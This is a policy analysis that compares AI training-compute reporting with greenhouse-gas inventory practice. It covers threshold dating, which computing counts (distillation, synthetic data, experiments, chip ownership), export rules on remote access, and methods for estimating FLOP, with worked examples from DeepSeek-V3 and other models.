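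There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that underlies today's language models, and the second was a better balance between model size and training data. Both save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so the right conversion factor would depend on a run's size as well as its date.

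If that is correct, small developers have gained less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest, which would make a threshold easier to enforce. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models. As Epoch AI notes, the conclusion requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute.

### Could governments re-date a threshold?

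The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a 2026 threshold matching the same capability would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If it falls tenfold each year, the threshold would be 10^22, which is below even the AI Act's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. A single H100 could do 10^22 FLOP of training in under ten months. Ho's 80% range would put the 2026 threshold anywhere between about 10^24 and 10^20, an uncertainty of about four orders of magnitude after three years. Methane's official weight, by comparison, changed by a third in 18 years, so governments could update it without much argument about the size of the correction.

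Governments and researchers also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise it to reduce the regulatory burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it covers only a few leading systems. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a threshold meant to cover only the top few would have to rise about as fast. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a limit meant to prevent dangerous models must fall as algorithms improve. The two sides disagree about the threshold's purpose, so a better estimate of algorithmic progress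 would not resolve the dispute.

The Commission can already change the figure by delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

AI reporting should copy climate practice's separation of the physical quantity from the weight applied to it. Developers should keep reporting plain FLOP, with the precision and counting rules stated, and regulators should put their judgement about capability into a dated threshold. "Effective compute", which multiplies FLOP by an estimate of algorithmic progress, would be a poor reporting unit while those estimates differ so much. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes regular reviews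 of the EU threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests calibrating thresholds against capability tests. A regulator who did both could set each new threshold by testing recent models of different sizes, without estimating a yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

Even a well-dated training threshold would miss some capability gains. A developer can improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training FLOP. None of the regimes surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to inference compute. It is also harder for a regulator than for an emissions compiler to apply a revision retroactively. Recalculating methane emissions for 1990 changes only the recorded figures, but a lower training threshold might cover models that thousands of people have already downloaded.

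## Deciding which computing a report must include

Parties that agree on a unit must still decide which computing to count. A developer may spend a year on experiments and two months training the model it releases, using chips that another company owns in another country. Climate negotiators faced similar questions, and their answers left some large gaps.

### Gaps in the emissions boundary

Countries report emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping separately from their national totals, because negotiators in the 1990s could not agree whether a ship's emissions belonged to the country that sold the fuel, the country where the ship was registered or the country that received the cargo. Together the two industries produce roughly 3% of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels. In Britain, the emissions reported separately equal about a tenth of the national total. In Singapore, the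 world's biggest seller of ship fuel, ships bought about 55 million tonnes in 2024, which emits about 170 million tonnes of CO2 when burned, nearly three times the country's national total.

A national total also leaves out the emissions other countries produce in making the country's imports. Between a fifth and a quarter of the world's CO2 comes from producing goods and services for buyers in another country. Britain's total would be roughly 50% higher if it counted emissions by what its residents consume. A country can therefore lower its reported emissions by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Inventories list emissions from ship fuel separately, so anyone can add them back to the total. But inventories have no line for emissions from imports, so researchers have to estimate these from trade statistics and models of the economy.

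Companies mostly follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary standard that sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what a company's own boilers, vehicles and generators emit. Scope 2 comes from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is everything else, including emissions from suppliers' factories and from customers' use of the company's products. Microsoft has put more than 95% of its emissions in Scope 3, partly because it counts the renewable power it buys as almost emission-free.

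Under these rules, an AI developer that runs its own data center reports the electricity in Scope 2. If it rents the same chips from a cloud company, the electricity falls under the developer's Scope 3 and the cloud company's Scope 2. The standard also leaves companies considerable choice. Latitude Media examined the big cloud companies' reports in 2024 and found them almost impossible to compare. For example, Google published the electricity use of its data centers, while Amazon published only a company-wide figure that included its warehouses.

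### What counts towards one model

A developer that wants a low compute figure can report only the final training run, which produces the version it releases.

Before the final run, developers try out ideas on small models, and some larger runs fail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to leave this computing out if it improved the model only through what people learned from it. This exclusion is practical because one experiment may inform several later models, and nobody can say which of them it belongs to.

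Some of the data that models train on is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. Unless the data are public, the Commission counts the computing used to generate them, including samples the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for this requirement to be removed, arguing that the computing has no direct connection to the data that end up in a large training run. That is a fair objection to tracing each sample, but a developer can log the total computing it used to generate data without doing so. The only difficulty is then dividing that total between models.

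After the main run, developers usually train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Epoch AI assumed that this later training took between 1% and 30% of the original model's compute for OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, a wide range that mostly reflects how little outsiders know. How much of this compute a report must include depends on the definition used, because much of it goes into generating the attempts, and only the next step changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission asks only for compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and a provider could argue that this excludes generating the attempts. For models that may be above the threshold, the Commission asks for cumulative compute, which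 as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

Distillation causes the sharpest disagreement. It trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", which makes the student more capable than its own compute would suggest. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call leaving out the teacher's training the "distillation loophole" and warn that an accounting standard with this loophole may be of little use. They criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending such a standard. They credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the teacher's training, but the final guidelines do not count it.

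Two arguments support the Commission's position. If five students learn from one teacher, a rule that adds the teacher's training to each student's total counts the same run five times. Also, a developer that distills a competitor's model usually does not know how much compute went into that model. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasoned estimate in that case. A simpler remedy is for the developer to name the teacher and list its compute on a separate line, outside the student's total, as emissions inventories do for ship fuel.

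Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the computing behind free, openly available models and data, since everybody starts with those. A regulator might still want to count the computing behind anything the same developer had released in about the previous six months. Otherwise, the developer could publish a half-finished model, continue building on it, and leave out the computing already used. Work done purely to reduce risks to society would also be excluded, so that no developer cuts safety testing to stay below a threshold. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that an auditor could check.

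One smaller exclusion is repeated calculation. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. The Commission leaves out the repeated calculations, while Casper and colleagues would count them. Either choice is defensible, but the chips draw power for the repeated work in both cases. A reviewer who compares a narrow compute figure with power records or chip logs has to add back everything the rules excluded, and the more the rules exclude, the less the reviewer can prove from the comparison.

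### How much the boundary changes the answer

The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it for the full cost of developing the model. The figure helped set off a one-day fall of nearly $600 billion in Nvidia's market value in January 2025.

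Casper and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose training is not included in the $5.6 million. This probably matters less than they suggest. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3's base model into the released version of R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the V3 figure. The experiments probably cost far more, but DeepSeek did not give their cost in its report.

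Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's models accounted for about a tenth of the company's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. It started from press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training that year, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure and arrived at a total of about $5 billion, excluding inference. To allow for the delay between training and release, it then counted the final runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, and estimated that they cost about $500 million.

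Most of that $500 million was for one model, GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated from rough inputs of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is only about a quarter of $5 billion, so we can be much more confident that final runs took a minority of the spending than that they took 10%.

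Two Chinese developers have since provided better data. MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of the models the companies released.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
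|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of the company's spending falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the spending total still includes research on them.

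The figures also measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs crash and chips sit idle between them. If final runs took 10% of the spending and got twice as many operations from each dollar, they would account for about 18% of the operations. A report that covered only the final run would still omit more than four-fifths of the compute.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gave an older and much lower estimate, putting total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. It relied on older models such as Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers had said that the full cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. The newer shares imply multiples of about 4 to 10. Part of the difference is again due to what each estimate counts, since a company's annual research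 budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases.

The Commission accepts a training-compute estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. That is a reasonable tolerance for measurement, but the choice of which computing to include can multiply the figure several times.

The better boundary depends on the claim. The final run is a fair guide to what a competitor would need to reproduce a model once the recipe is known. Denain and Wu note that a follower who learns from the leaders could reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. The final run is a poor measure for a promise to slow down or stop development, because a developer could keep a promise that covered only final runs while spending nine-tenths of its research budget as before.

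### What three laws count

The European and American laws that use compute thresholds define training compute differently. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and has since amended it, taking much of the new wording from California's SB 53. The original text still matters because it dealt with distillation directly.

| | EU guidelines (systemic-risk test) | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
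|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | No | Not mentioned | No, for the cost test |
| Training of a teacher model | No | Not mentioned | No, but a separate test for the student |

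The RAISE Act's cost test covered only the final training run, priced at market rates for cloud computing. A separate test treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own training run cost more than $5 million. This closes the loophole for distilled models without double counting, because the original model's compute doesn't have to be added to the distilled model's. But the test depends on knowing that distillation took place, and a developer that distilled a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms has a strong reason not to disclose it.

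SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", but does not specify how to treat data generated by another model. The Commission's guidelines are far more detailed but not binding. They explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act and will enforce it, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

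A developer could therefore give three correct answers when asked how much compute a model took. Casper and colleagues' itemized report would resolve most of this ambiguity. It would give a figure for each activity, so a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento could add up the ones its own law covers, much as a reader of an emissions inventory can apply a different warming weight to the tonnes of methane.

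### Owners, hosts and users

As with imported steel, it can be unclear whose report should include a chip. One company may own the chip, another may run the building that houses it, and a third may use it over the internet, all from different countries. National emissions inventories count emissions in the country where they occur, regardless of who owns the factory.

Ownership is an especially poor guide to which computing an AI developer should report. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing in 2024 but owned hardly any chips. A rule that covered only the chips a company owned would have missed almost all of the computing OpenAI used. Epoch AI now has a separate dataset, *Data on AI Chip Users* (2026), that counts the computing leading developers use.

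A report can also make the opposite mistake and omit hardware that the company owns. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not its own hardware, so the true share of its final runs may be lower than 12.3%. Assigning computing to whoever uses it also leaves some cases unclear. Microsoft owned the data centers that OpenAI used in 2024, and it also ran licensed copies of OpenAI's models for its own products. The computing for those products was probably not included in OpenAI's $1.8 billion for inference, even though it ran OpenAI's models.

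US export law has recently shifted its focus from who owns and hosts chips towards who uses them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. But since 2009 it had held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent them in a third country. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, that closed this route.

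Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The rule also applies if the data center's owner changes the use of the chips after the original sale. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

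"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 12 million units is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

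The limit covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, which share work over a network as one system. A customer might also exploit this boundary, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects industry to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

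The rule is a licensing requirement and doesn't create a public record of who uses what computing. But to comply, an operator must find out who its customers' parent companies are and how much computing each customer gets, which is most of the information a report by user would need. An earlier US rule, from January 2026, already requires something close to such a report. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters who want to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China must give BIS a list of the intended cloud customers located in China and several other countries. That list is based on the customer's own location, while the November rule is based on the parent company's, so the Singapore subsidiary might appear under one and not the other.

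A reporting system for AI computing should record the owner, host and user of every group of chips. The owner has the purchase invoices, the host has the power bills, and the user knows what the chips calculated. If a developer reports 3,000 rented chips, the cloud company's report should show 3,000 chips rented to that developer. Corporate emissions accounts overlap in the same way, since emissions from the coal a power station burns are in the generator's Scope 1 and its customers' Scope 2. The overlap is useful for checking reports against each other, but adding them together would count the same chips more than once. Anyone calculating a world total would have to use reports from only one of the three parties, and the host is the easiest choice because a chip is in only one building at a time.

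### One developer under three boundaries

Suppose a British developer called Larkfield released one model in 2026. The company owned 1,000 H100s in Leeds, rented 3,000 in London and 2,000 in Malaysia, and had access to all of them all year. The table gives its computing in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Activity | Narrow boundary | EU guidelines | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 | 8 | 8 |
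| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | – | 1 | 1 |
| Training an unreleased teacher model | – | – | 12 |
| Experiments and failed runs | – | – | 20 |
| Testing | – | – | 0.5 |
| Answering customers | – | – | 25 |
| **Total** | **8** | **10.5** | **68** |

Under the narrow boundary, Larkfield reports only the chips it owns and its main training run, which come to 1,000 H100s and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This leaves out five-sixths of the chips and nearly nine-tenths of the computing. A reviewer who checked the two figures against each other would find nothing wrong, because 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could finish such a run in under eight months.

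Under the EU guidelines, the model's compute is just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But the guidelines allow a tolerance of 30%, so Larkfield could in good faith estimate 8.1 × 10^24 and conclude that it didn't need to notify the Commission. The teacher model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also over the threshold. The Commission might never learn of it, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market and Larkfield did not release the teacher. The Commission also wouldn't see the computing used to answer customers. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* points out the same gap in the Act's energy documentation.

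If national reports counted chips by where they are hosted, Britain's would show 4,000 of Larkfield's chips and Malaysia's would show the other 2,000. Only a report that counted chips by user would show all 6,000. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could have performed about 76 × 10^24 FLOP in the year, but the wide report lists 68 × 10^24. Idle time, or chips that ran below 40%, may explain the difference. But the difference is also about the size of Larkfield's main training run, so a reviewer would want to see the usage records before accepting either explanation.

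## Estimating training compute by simple and detailed methods

After a developer decides which training runs to include, it needs to estimate the compute each one used. Developers rarely count operations directly. Like emissions compilers, they calculate the total from quantities they already know, and some of these calculations are much rougher than others. Climate reporting has rules on when a rough estimate is good enough.

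### One coal fleet at three tiers

Take again the country whose power stations burn 10 million tonnes of hard coal a year. Under Tier 1, the compiler uses the IPCC's default values, which for this type of coal are 25.8 gigajoules (GJ) of heat per tonne and 94.6 kg of CO2 per gigajoule:

10 million tonnes × 25.8 GJ per tonne × 94.6 kg of CO2 per GJ = 24.4 million tonnes of CO2

Under Tier 2, the compiler replaces the defaults with national figures. If laboratories find that the country's coal yields 24.5 GJ per tonne and emits 95 kg of CO2 per GJ, the total falls to 23.3 million tonnes of CO2. Under Tier 3, each power station analyzes its own coal and the unburnt carbon in its ash, or measures the CO2 in its chimney. If the stations' figures add up to 22.9 million tonnes, the Tier 1 estimate was about 7% too high.

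The choice of tier can matter more than that. CCSI, a research center at Columbia University, estimated emissions from the German iron and steel industry using several of the permitted methods and got significantly different results. It also notes that the IPCC calculated its default factors from data that OECD countries collected in the early 1990s, so they may fit other countries poorly.

Higher tiers are usually more accurate, but they cost more and are more complicated, according to the development institute IIED (2023). The IPCC therefore provides decision trees to help compilers choose a tier. The choice depends largely on whether a source is a "key category". To find key categories, the compiler ranks all sources by size and works down the list until they cover 95% of the national total. Sources that strongly affect the trend can also qualify. Key categories need a higher tier, according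 to *Methodological Choice and Key Category Analysis* (2023), a chapter of the EMEP Guidebook (a European manual for air-pollution inventories) that draws on the IPCC's guidance. The IPCC makes allowances for countries that lack the resources to meet this requirement. Countries can use Tier 1 for all other sources.

### How compilers combine uncertainties

Compilers also estimate how wrong each figure could be. UNFCCC (2025) training slides ask for a 95% confidence interval for each category and for the total. The simpler of the two accepted methods is error propagation, which the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute summarizes in two rules. For a product, such as activity data × emission factor, the rule is

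U_E = √(U_A² + U_F²)

where U_A and U_F are the uncertainties of the activity data and the emission factor, and U_E is that of the resulting emissions. Each is half the width of the 95% confidence interval, as a percentage of the estimate. If the compiler knows the coal tonnage to within 2% and the emission factor to within 5%, the uncertainty of the product is √(4 + 25), or 5.4%.

For a sum of two sources with emissions E_1 and E_2, the rule is

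U_total = √((U_1 × E_1)² + (U_2 × E_2)²) ÷ (E_1 + E_2)

Suppose the country also has landfills that emit 2 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, give or take 50%. The error is 1.3 million tonnes for coal and 1 million for the landfills, so the total of 26 million tonnes is uncertain by about 6%. The landfills emit a twelfth as much as the coal but add nearly as much uncertainty.

Error propagation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and it works poorly when errors are correlated. If ten power stations all use the same wrong emission factor, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling. In such cases, inventory compilers can use a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the inventory thousands of times with randomly varied inputs.

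### Two formulas for training compute

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats. A study from the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains the factor of 6. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter, which brings the total to six.

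The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilization, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved on useful work. Utilization is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. According to the JRC, utilization is typically between 20% and 60% when developers train language models.

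The hardware formula is like calculating emissions from coal, with chip time as the activity data and H × U as the emission factor. But developers seldom publish their utilization. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 of the models in its analysis of training compute, so any default value for utilization would rest on little evidence.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient test because DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. For a model of this kind, P should be the number of parameters it uses for each token:

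6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An H800 has the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The hardware formula then gives

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × U = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP × U

The two estimates agree only if U is about 35%. Other assumptions about utilization give very different answers.

| Utilization | Where the figure comes from | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
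|---|---|---|
| 20% | Bottom of the JRC's range | 1.9 |
| 35% | Agreement with 6 × P × D | 3.3 |
| 39% | DeepSeek's own figure | 3.7 |
| 60% | Top of the JRC's range | 5.7 |
| 100% | Physical limit at 16-bit precision | 9.5 |

The 39% comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, which also puts training at 250 billion operations per token. The simple formula gives 222 billion because it leaves out attention, the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the text. At 250 billion operations per token, the model-based estimate rises to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the hardware formula gives at 39%.

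The agreement between the two estimates is not strong confirmation, because the hardware estimate already contains the model-based one. Engineers cannot measure this kind of utilization directly, so they time how many tokens the chips process and multiply by the operations per token. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per chip per second. Multiplying by 250 billion operations per token gives 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 39% of the peak.

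Even the chip-hours may not be an independent figure. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2.664 million chip-hours, which is the total it reported. Someone probably multiplied the normal rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the cluster's logs, which would also show interruptions.

A reviewer can still check the utilization that a report implies, though this is better at catching underreported chip-hours than underreported training. If DeepSeek had declared only half its chip-hours, the implied utilization would have been 78%, far above the usual range. If it had declared only half its tokens, the implied utilization would have been about 19%, which a slow network or frequent crashes could easily explain.

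The last row of the table needs no assumption about utilization. At 16-bit precision, the chips cannot do more than 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours. If the whole run had used that precision, a reviewer who trusted the chip-hours would know that it stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit, where the limit is twice as high.

### Where the formulas fail

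**Sparse models.** DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, called experts, that sends each token through only a few of them. Using all 671 billion parameters in the model-based formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times too much. Counting only the active parameters fixes this, but the chips also spend time sending tokens to the right experts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for models published on the Hugging Face website, corrects for that time. In 100 matched comparisons of small models, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that models with 32 experts needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours as ordinary ones, although the formula gives the same compute for both. Average utilization was 22.0% for the sparse models and 35.7% for the ordinary ones. Calculating a sparse model's compute from chip-hours with a default utilization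 taken from ordinary models would therefore overstate it by about 60%.

Attention takes more compute as texts get longer. For Llama 3.1, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the JRC found that the simple formula gave an estimate only about 6% below that of a detailed calculation. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

**Reinforcement learning.** *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter per token for generating each attempt at a task, 2 for running a reference copy of the model that keeps the training from drifting too far, and 6 for the usual update. The simple formula counts only the update, so it misses 40% of the compute. It can miss far more when a model searches before it acts. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each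 move in its practice games and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, according to the JRC.

Leaving out the later stages of training was a small problem when the EU drafted the AI Act, because the main stage then took 90–99% of a model's training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Later stages now take a larger share, and published figures don't always include them. For example, *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the simple formula to compare small models, but leaves reinforcement learning out of its own model's figure and counts different stages for different competitors.

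The hardware formula works for every kind of training, but the utilization figure has to match the training stage. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) calculates the compute of an Italian model stage by stage. Utilization averaged 21% in the main stage, 14% during training on longer texts, 8% in an intermediate stage, and well below 10% in the final stages. The total was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The model uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth less.

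If a developer measures utilization against a chip's 16-bit peak speed and a reviewer multiplies it by the 8-bit peak, the compute estimate will be twice what it should be. For DeepSeek-V3, this error would give 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A report therefore has to state which peak speed the utilization refers to. When a run mixes number formats and nobody can separate them, the JRC recommends using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overstate the compute.

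**Chip-hours.** *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, gives about 6 million chip-hours for the main run, excluding failures, downtime and loading. It estimates that a realistic run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The report's compute figure of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP implies a utilization of 32% with the lower chip-hour figure and 21% with the higher one.

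### What the EU and the industry accept

The European Commission lets providers use either formula, or any other method that they believe meets its 30% tolerance. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

An uncertainty of 30% can be hard to achieve. If a developer knows its chip-hours to within 5% but knows only that utilization was between 20% and 60%, the product rule gives an uncertainty of about 50% in its compute estimate. To reach 30% with the hardware formula, it must measure its own utilization. If it assumes the same utilization for ten runs, adding up the runs does not reduce the percentage error, as with the ten power stations.

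The guidelines do not define utilization precisely, which may already be causing confusion. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report that follows the Commission's annex, gives 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model. This is 2.2 times what a uniform utilization of 30% would give, mainly because the report puts utilization at 85% in one long stage and 56% in another. The 85% figure is so far above the JRC's range that it may measure something else, such as the share of time a chip is busy, even if it is working slowly, which monitoring software also calls "utilization".

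The methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, as one of the Commission's examples shows. For an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumed 50% utilization and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Those numbers match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta says has 1.23 billion parameters and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. With Meta's figures, the model-based formula gives about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose AI, while the Commission's estimate is well above it. Utilization was probably nearer 5% than 50%, unless the chip-hours include other work.

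That is an extreme case. The JRC compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is still more than the 30% the Commission allows. The JRC recommends that developers report both estimates and combine them by taking the geometric mean (the square root of their product).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also accepts both methods and counts all operations equally. It would allow any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. It describes the model-based formula as more precise and often preferable, whereas the JRC mainly recommends the hardware one. The model-based formula uses parameter and token counts, which a developer knows almost exactly but may regard as trade secrets, and which an outsider has little chance of checking. The hardware formula uses chip-hours, which are less sensitive and which a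 cloud company can confirm.

### A possible tier table for AI

No regulator uses tiers for training compute. We constructed the table below by combining the IPCC's approach with advice from the JRC and the Forum.

| Tier | Largest run it may cover | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default values | 10^24 FLOP | Chip-hours × peak speed, with utilization set at 100% | Cloud bills or chip records |
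| 2. Model-based | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Operations per token × tokens for each stage, including generated text, with a hardware estimate beside it | Model design and token counts |
| 3. Metered | No limit | Chip-hours and measured speed for each stage, checked against a Tier 2 estimate | Logs that reviewers can open and sample |

The limit for Tier 2 is half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The JRC cites earlier work that found the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, so a run estimated at less than half the threshold is unlikely to be over it. An equivalent of the key-category rule would also help, because a developer could otherwise split its work into many medium-sized runs. Under this rule, the largest runs that together make up 95% of a developer's declared compute would need at least Tier 2.

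Tier 3 would be a burden. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every half hour, and the JRC considers complete logs for every chip too unwieldy to submit. It suggests that regulators accept averages for the number of chips, utilization and running time. Reviewers could then ask for the full logs from a few days they choose. Those logs would still be the developer's own records, whereas a power station's chimney monitor is usually a certified instrument that an outside laboratory tests.

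### Choosing the tier with the lowest figure

When people can choose among several estimation methods, they are tempted to pick the one that gives the most favorable result. A government can do this when estimating emissions from its steel industry, but the key-category rule limits its options and reviewers can question its choice. Under the EU guidelines, a developer with estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP could report the lower one in good faith and stay below the threshold.

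This could happen with real models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold. This estimate leaves out attention, which added 13% for DeepSeek-V3, though the new model handles attention more efficiently. It also leaves out the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained separate expert models with reinforcement learning and distilled them into one. Almost any more detailed method would probably put the model over the threshold.

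The best protection is to make the crude method give the highest figure, so Tier 1 in the table sets utilization at 100%. When checking whether a run exceeded a limit, the cautious assumption is a high one, not the 30% that *Thomson* calls "conservative". A small developer loses little by overstating its compute. Tier 1 would put the Italian model at about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, five times its developers' estimate but still far below 10^25. It would put DeepSeek-V3 at 1.9 × 10^25 at 8-bit speed, giving DeepSeek a strong reason to provide better evidence. The EU's carbon border levy similarly makes importers without verified factory data use default values with a mark-up.

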